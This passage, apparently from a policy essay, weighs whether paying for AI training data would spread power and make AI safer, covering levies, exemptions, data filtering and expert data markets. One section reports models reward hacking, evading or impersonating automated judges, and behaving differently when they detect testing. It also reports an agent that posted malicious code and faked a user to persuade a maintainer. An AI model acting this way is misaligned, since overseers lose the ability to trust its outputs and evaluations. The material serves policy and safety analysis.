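Small developers can avoid most of the cost of training data by starting from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. A company that adapts such a model to legal or medical work needs only a small dataset of its own. This doesn't help a newcomer who wants to train a model from scratch. Vincent and colleagues add that open models don't spread power much if the best closed models stay ahead, or if only companies with a lot of capital can make money from the open ones.

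Developers could also avoid payment by training on another model's answers, which is far cheaper than buying new human text. A lab that paid for its text could end up subsidising a rival that copied its model's answers. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers. Many labs forbid this in their terms of service but struggle to detect it. A law requiring payment would have to specify whether developers who train on another model's answers owe anything to the people whose writing shaped those answers.

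Labs can also train in a country that doesn't require payment, such as Japan or, if the Delhi High Court's provisional view holds, India. The UK government knows of no leading general-purpose model trained in British data centres, although people in Britain help develop some.

Large companies can train models wherever the law suits them. A small British firm that adapts existing models may find it harder to train abroad, so the UK government suggests that copyright law could affect it more than a large American developer. Around one in three British AI start-ups say they are considering a move. Over 25% cite better funding or a larger market, and a little over 10% cite regulation of any kind, so copyright isn't the main reason. If a duty to pay depended on where training happened, it would fall mostly on developers who couldn't move their training abroad.

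### Charging where the model is sold

Several proposals, including Open Future's levy, charge for access to customers instead. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026), a British paper, would allow training if developers made compulsory payments, kept auditable records and followed rules for access to the UK market. Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons* describes India's plan to collect payment after training as a similar idea.

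The UK government warns that leading developers might leave Britain if full licensing cost more than the British market was worth, and that start-ups would then lose access to the models they build on. Meta held back a Llama model from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, but the UK government also notes that developers have not left the EU over its transparency rules.

The form of payment also makes a large difference to whether smaller developers are shut out. Suppose a foreign lab earns £10 million a year in Britain. A 5% levy would cost it £500,000, and it would stay as long as its margin on British sales was more than 5% before the levy. If it instead had to license every work in its training data for £50 million before it could sell anything, it would leave. A lab earning £1 billion in Britain would pay the £50 million and stay. Requiring full licences as a condition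 of sale could therefore leave the market to the biggest suppliers, which is roughly what the rule's supporters want to prevent.

In March 2026 the UK government declined to choose among its options and said it wouldn't change copyright law until it was confident the change would meet its aims.

### Exemptions and thresholds

Legislators could exempt small companies, as Sanders's bill does by starting at $200 million a year in AI sales. An exemption could discourage growth, though, if the levy applies to all of a lab's revenue once it passes the threshold. Under a 5% levy with a $100 million threshold, a lab that grew from $99 million to $101 million would owe $5.05 million, more than the $2 million in revenue it gained. If the levy applied only to revenue above the threshold, the lab would owe $50,000.

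A revenue threshold that exempts small developers also needs to count the whole corporate group, or a large company could avoid paying by putting its models in a small subsidiary. Revenue is a poor measure of size in this industry, because a lab can raise billions of dollars before it sells anything. Such a lab would owe nothing until it had customers. That is arguably right for a levy meant to share income, but it would give a well-funded newcomer the same relief as one with little money.

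Vincent and colleagues suggest that data intermediaries could release some of their data under open licences that let everyone use it for free except market leaders, which would have to negotiate. The EU's legal category for very large online platforms could serve as a model for defining market leaders. Small labs would then pay nothing for this data, and the intermediaries would keep their bargaining power over the richest companies.

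A company could also exploit a research exemption by funding a university to train a model without paying for the data, then building a product on the result. Open Future's proposal avoids this because its exemption ends once somebody sells access to the model. A start-up that hosts an open model would owe the same percentage as a large lab, but on much smaller sales. It is harder to decide whether the exemption should cover companies that earn nothing directly from an open model but benefit when other people use it.

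### Giving small labs more data

Governments could also make more data available to everyone. Public collections such as the Protein Data Bank, which holds the structures of proteins, and the EU's Copernicus satellite images already give small developers data they can use. One lab's use of a text doesn't prevent another's, so a government could license it once for all labs. At HarperCollins's rate of $5,000 a title, 100,000 books would cost $500 million, while ten labs buying separately would pay a total of $5 billion. Publishers would ask for more than $500 million, since they would be giving up the other sales. The largest labs could also use a public collection for free, which is the problem that Vincent and colleagues raise about all public information.

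A July 2026 decision under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, requires Google to give rivals anonymised records of what people search for and which results they click. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the decision also covers AI chatbots that search the web, and sharing must start in January 2027, although Google can still challenge the decision in court.

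Under the price rules, Google may charge what it costs to provide the data, plus a reasonable return on the capital it uses. In exceptional cases it may add a further margin, but never for small and medium-sized companies. But part of the charge is fixed, because the buyers split the set-up costs equally. If those costs came to €10 million, five buyers would each pay €2 million, and twenty would each pay €500,000.

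Some companies will be too small to take part. An applicant must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. It must also have run a search service there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. It has to pass an independent audit before it gets any data, and another every year. These conditions protect the privacy of people who use Google, but they are also the kind of fixed costs that weigh most on small companies.

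The order doesn't help a small lab build its own model, because recipients may use the data only to improve their search services, not to train general-purpose AI.

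## Would paying for data make AI safer?

Nobody seems to have tested whether labs that pay for data build safer models than labs that don't. The fullest case for a link is a position paper by Vincent and colleagues, which offers arguments but no measurements, and most claims against a link are arguments too. A model counts as safe here if people can't use it to do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon, and if it does what its developers intend.

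### Records and filters

To pay people according to how much their data helped, a lab has to know whose data it has and how it used that data. Jia and colleagues propose that every dataset and model carry a record of its sources, however small, and of the steps used to make it from them. Few labs keep such records now. A licence doesn't provide this record because it lists only what the buyer may do with the data.

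Better records might also help labs keep dangerous material out of training. Text of unknown origin is risky because nobody has checked it for harmful material. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) raises the same concern about text from AI systems whose own sources are undisclosed.

The best evidence that removing dangerous material from training data works comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. A larger model read 24,453 specialist documents and listed terms typical of them. A program then flagged training documents that contained at least two of these terms. A classifier, a small model trained to sort documents, could review the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones.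 The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the language model.

The two main filtered versions dropped every flagged document from the first 500 billion tokens, or 8.42% of the documents. For the last 50 billion tokens, one version dropped every flagged document (9.36%) and the other dropped only those the classifier rejected (4.96%).

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless questions about closely related biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. When the models had to judge each answer separately, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. These models did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

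Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, which usually undoes its safeguards quickly. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pre-training data for their models, then tried to undo the effect by training the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards that developers add after pre-training.

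Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger than any in these experiments.

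Filtering has limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. Removing toxic text has also worked less well than removing scientific facts, and has sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful answers. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents but not for general tendencies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that it works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Some harmful skills are also hard to separate from useful ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

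None of this shows that payment helps. O'Brien and colleagues filtered web text that nobody had been paid for, using a program that checked the words in each document, not who wrote it. The developer of Beam, a language model, also used automatic filters to remove sexual content and personal data, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A developer can't tell from an ownership record whether a document contains a dangerous paragraph. Even stray passages can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

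Records help more when the source shows what the data contains. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). They could do this because biologists label genomes by organism, without being paid by AI labs.

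Records can also help after training. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a way to train a model to name the dataset behind an answer when a user adds a special token to the question. A lab could use this to trace bad behaviour to its source. The method tracks whole datasets because tracking single examples would take too much computing.

A lab needs detailed records if it pays by the item or by measured contribution, but not if it pays a levy on revenue. A law could also require the records without requiring any payment, so the link between payment and this kind of safety is fairly weak. Researchers could test whether the records help by asking two teams to filter the same text, giving only one team the source records, and comparing how well models trained on each version answer questions about the material the teams tried to remove.

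### Bargaining over uses

Contributors who bargain together could ask for limits on what a lab builds and for reports on how it uses their data. Vincent and colleagues urge AI safety advocates to fund such groups. They argue that labs working closely with contributors would choose data more carefully and could better predict harm. They also want outsiders to hold information that AI systems haven't seen, because governments and researchers need it to test those systems.

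Holding back some data for testing is probably the most practical of these ideas. Suppose an association of hospitals licenses 95,000 patient cases to a lab and keeps 5,000 back. An auditor could test the finished model on those 5,000 cases, and the lab couldn't have trained on the answers. The licence fee would pay for maintaining both sets. The hospitals could also keep a test set without licensing any data, but they would need other funding.

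Limits on how data is used depend on members caring about them. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) reports interviews with people who contributed to datasets on online harm and AI safety made by the Indian organisation Tattle. Not all of them saw safety as a priority, and most thought they lacked the expertise to decide how to deal with technology platforms. One contributor questioned the licensing terms and pressed for more control, but that was an exception.

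Suppose a lab offers a group of 100,000 contributors $10 million for unrestricted use of their data, or $8 million if it has to accept an annual audit. Choosing the audit would cost each member $20. Members who joined for the money will probably vote against it, and a lab that dislikes audits can widen the gap between the two offers until they do.

Contractual limits would also bind only the lab that agreed to them. If another developer trained on answers from that lab's model, the contributors would have no contract with that developer. Contributors could secure such limits only through voluntary bargaining, because under a compulsory licence they couldn't threaten to withhold their data.

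Unpaid users can also take their data to a rival lab, and *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* argues that recent changes in AI have made this much easier. But for this to make AI safer, users have to know which lab is more careful, and they may prefer using a less careful one.

The Internet Licensing Collective and similar groups will provide some evidence as they sign contracts. Researchers could check whether these contracts limit how data is used more often than contracts signed by publishers who negotiate alone, and whether any lab has changed a product because of a limit.

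### Slowing development

If data cost more, labs might build powerful models more slowly, which would give researchers and governments longer to prepare. A recent estimate suggests how little some delays achieve. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect on 1 December. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, compares it with a waiting period, during which a lab can't use a new model for AI research:

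| Measure | Median estimate of the delay |
|---|---|
| Start one pre-training run six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | about 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research |
| Wait 60–90 days | about 2 months until AI can fully automate AI research |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. It is small because research continues while the training run waits. The other two rows assume that labs apply the waiting period to every new model.

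A levy would probably slow progress by a similar amount to the six-week delay. If the cost of a leading model keeps doubling every nine months, a lab that spent 5% less on each run because of a 5% levy would reach any given size of run about 20 days later. If delaying pre-training by six weeks sets progress back two or three days, a 20-day delay would set it back about one. The setback would be longer if the lab also cut its research, and could approach 20 days if it cut all its spending by the same proportion. A lab might not cut anything if its investors were willing to cover the levy.

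Labs can avoid much of a high price per item by repeating and rewriting the text they already have, so it may slow them less than expected. Some supporters of payment don't want it to slow AI at all. RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* predicts that datasets controlled by contributors would make progress "both faster and more responsible". Vincent and colleagues also expect bargaining to improve the technology by keeping it supplied with new human work. If these predictions are right, they weaken the case for payment as a way to slow AI down.

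How much a delay helps also depends on what labs do with the time. Anthropic says it is using the six weeks for security and alignment, but a lab that pays a levy wouldn't have to do the same. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, probably with an agreement between the United States and China. Paying for data can't provide that, and if only one country required it, labs elsewhere could catch up.

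This argument is the weakest of those claiming that payment would make AI safer. The AI Futures Project could test it fairly easily by running its forecasting model with 5% less money for computing instead of a delayed start. After a levy took effect, researchers could check whether labs trained smaller models or released them less often.

### Who holds the power

Vincent and colleagues treat the concentration of money and control as a safety problem in itself. They argue that any company or AI system that came to dominate the economy would have had to set safety aside to get there, so competition would favour the least careful. They propose creating many centres of power, including organisations that control their members' data. People whose main interest isn't data payments share the concern. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence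 (AI far more capable than people) until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries.

Payments would have to be large to change who has power. Fifty cents a year for each web user would be too little. Sanders's bill would shift power, but a government that controlled the leading AI companies would also be a concentration of power. A collective that can refuse a lab access to its members' data would spread power more widely, although it would have much less power than that government.

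Some ways of paying for data could instead concentrate power by shutting out smaller labs, and it is unclear whether fewer labs would race less. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists reasons competing companies neglect safety, including pressure from shareholders and the temptation to let others pay for precautions that benefit everyone.

The second reason is easier to overcome when there are few labs. Suppose a safety test costs $30 million and saves the industry $100 million by preventing an accident that would scare off every lab's customers. If two labs split the market equally, each saves $50 million, so it is worth it for either one to pay for the test alone. If ten labs split it equally, each saves only $10 million, so none of them will pay alone.

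On the other hand, two labs racing each other have more reason to hurry than ten that will later share the market, because the winner gets a bigger prize. The leading labs are already close to each other. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The remark comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also argues that a careful lab can start a "Race to the Top", in which others copy its safety practices to attract staff. Amodei thinks this works best when the careful lab is ahead, so it matters which labs survive as well as how many.

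Researchers could help settle this by studying how labs behave, such as whether they cut safety tests short when a close rival is about to release a model, and whether they do so more often when there are more rivals.

### When human judgement gets dearer

Labs pay people to judge a model's answers, and they also use other models as judges. If human judges were paid more, labs would have more reason to use automated ones, which may be easier to fool. This applies only to measures that raise the price of new human work, such as minimum rates or a union for raters. A levy on revenue or a licence for old books wouldn't make human judging more expensive.

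There is good evidence that models learn to fool automated judges. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens during reinforcement learning. A model sometimes finds a way to score well without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers can add an automated monitor that penalises cheating, but the monitor misses some of it and training reinforces what it misses. A monitor that works well at first can therefore fail to detect cheating later. Models have learned to cheat too subtly for a judge to notice, and even to impersonate the judge.

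Hu and colleagues instead confined what the model learned from detected cheating to a set of parameters that they removed after training. This also prevented cheating that the monitors couldn't detect, but they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, warned in Toronto in November 2026 that models are learning to game their grading. He pointed to a British government test in which an AI agent posted malicious code and created a fake user to persuade the person in charge of the project to accept it (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He also said AI systems can tell when people are testing them and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

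But human judges have the same weakness. A model trained on people's ratings learns to give answers people like, which may not be the most honest or useful ones. The warning therefore gives little support to the idea that cheap human judgement would solve the problem. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

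Higher pay might also change little because human review already costs so much more than model review. In the earlier example, a lawyer's review of one answer costs $50. At the price Doubleword quoted for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model could read and grade a 2,000-token answer for about four cents, less than a thousandth as much. Labs that still pay people despite that difference must think people catch something the models miss. If reviewers' pay rose by half, a lab with $1 million to spend would get about 13,300 reviews instead of 20,000, which is a real loss of oversight but not a complete switch to models.

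A lab could measure the effect by training the same model three times with the same budget each time, once with human judges, once with automated judges and once with a mixture. Experts who hadn't taken part in the training would then look for cheating in each version. The results would show whether human judges are worth paying more for.

### Paying for dangerous knowledge

Paid data markets can also reward experts for supplying knowledge that the public web lacks. This is useful in fields like law and banking, but risky when the knowledge is how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

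The experiments by O'Brien and colleagues show why the price of such expertise matters. Their attempts to put the missing biology back into filtered models took about 17 hours on two chips, or around $70 at the $2 an hour per chip assumed earlier. Suitable text is much harder to get. The data and tests they used had cost their makers over $200,000, although this material was fairly harmless and covered more than biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore think good data may be the main obstacle for an attacker, costing perhaps tens of thousands of dollars.

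Labs advertise a rate of $170 an hour for condensed matter physicists. At that rate, $200,000 buys about 1,200 hours of an expert's time. A malicious buyer could find these experts through the data companies that already recruit them, especially if a company didn't check who its customers were.

Commissioned work carries this risk most directly, but paying for data by its marginal value could also encourage people to reveal dangerous knowledge, because it rewards them for writing down what nobody else has. Such knowledge is often scarce because the people who have it choose not to write it down. A bonus for originality would create a similar incentive unless the scheme excluded dangerous subjects. A levy that paid everyone equally would not reward anyone for revealing a secret.

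Labs also need these experts for safety work. Specialists wrote the questions that O'Brien and colleagues used to check what their models knew. A lab that couldn't hire biologists would find it harder to test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. A sensible rule would let approved buyers pay for such work and limit who can see the results.

This remains a plausible risk more than a documented one, because an attacker can already try to hire an expert, and wider data payments might make that only slightly easier. O'Brien and colleagues say that researchers do not yet understand well how the effort put into a dangerous dataset relates to the dataset's effect on a model. They could study this safely with a harmless subject such as medicine, by giving teams different budgets to buy expert text and measuring how much of the missing knowledge each team could restore to a filtered model.

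### Money for safety work

Money a lab pays for data could come out of its safety budget. Suppose a lab has $1 billion in revenue, spends all of it, and puts $100 million into safety. A 5% levy on revenue would cost it $50 million. If it cuts everything by the same proportion, safety loses $5 million, but if it protects the work that brings in customers and takes the full $50 million from safety, the safety budget falls by half.

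The shareholder pressure described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes the larger cut to safety work more likely, but some safety work costs little. The classifier used by O'Brien and colleagues took less than 1% of the computing for training, so a lab would save little by dropping it. Laws that require safety tests or outside audits would also limit how much a lab could cut.

Anthropic's case is a partial test, because the company delayed its training run despite the cost of the piracy settlement. But one company's choice is weak evidence of what others would do, particularly as Anthropic was growing fast enough to absorb the cost. Labs could provide better evidence by publishing how many staff and how much computing they devote to safety, before and after a large data bill. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a lab has paid its contributors by cutting its safety work.
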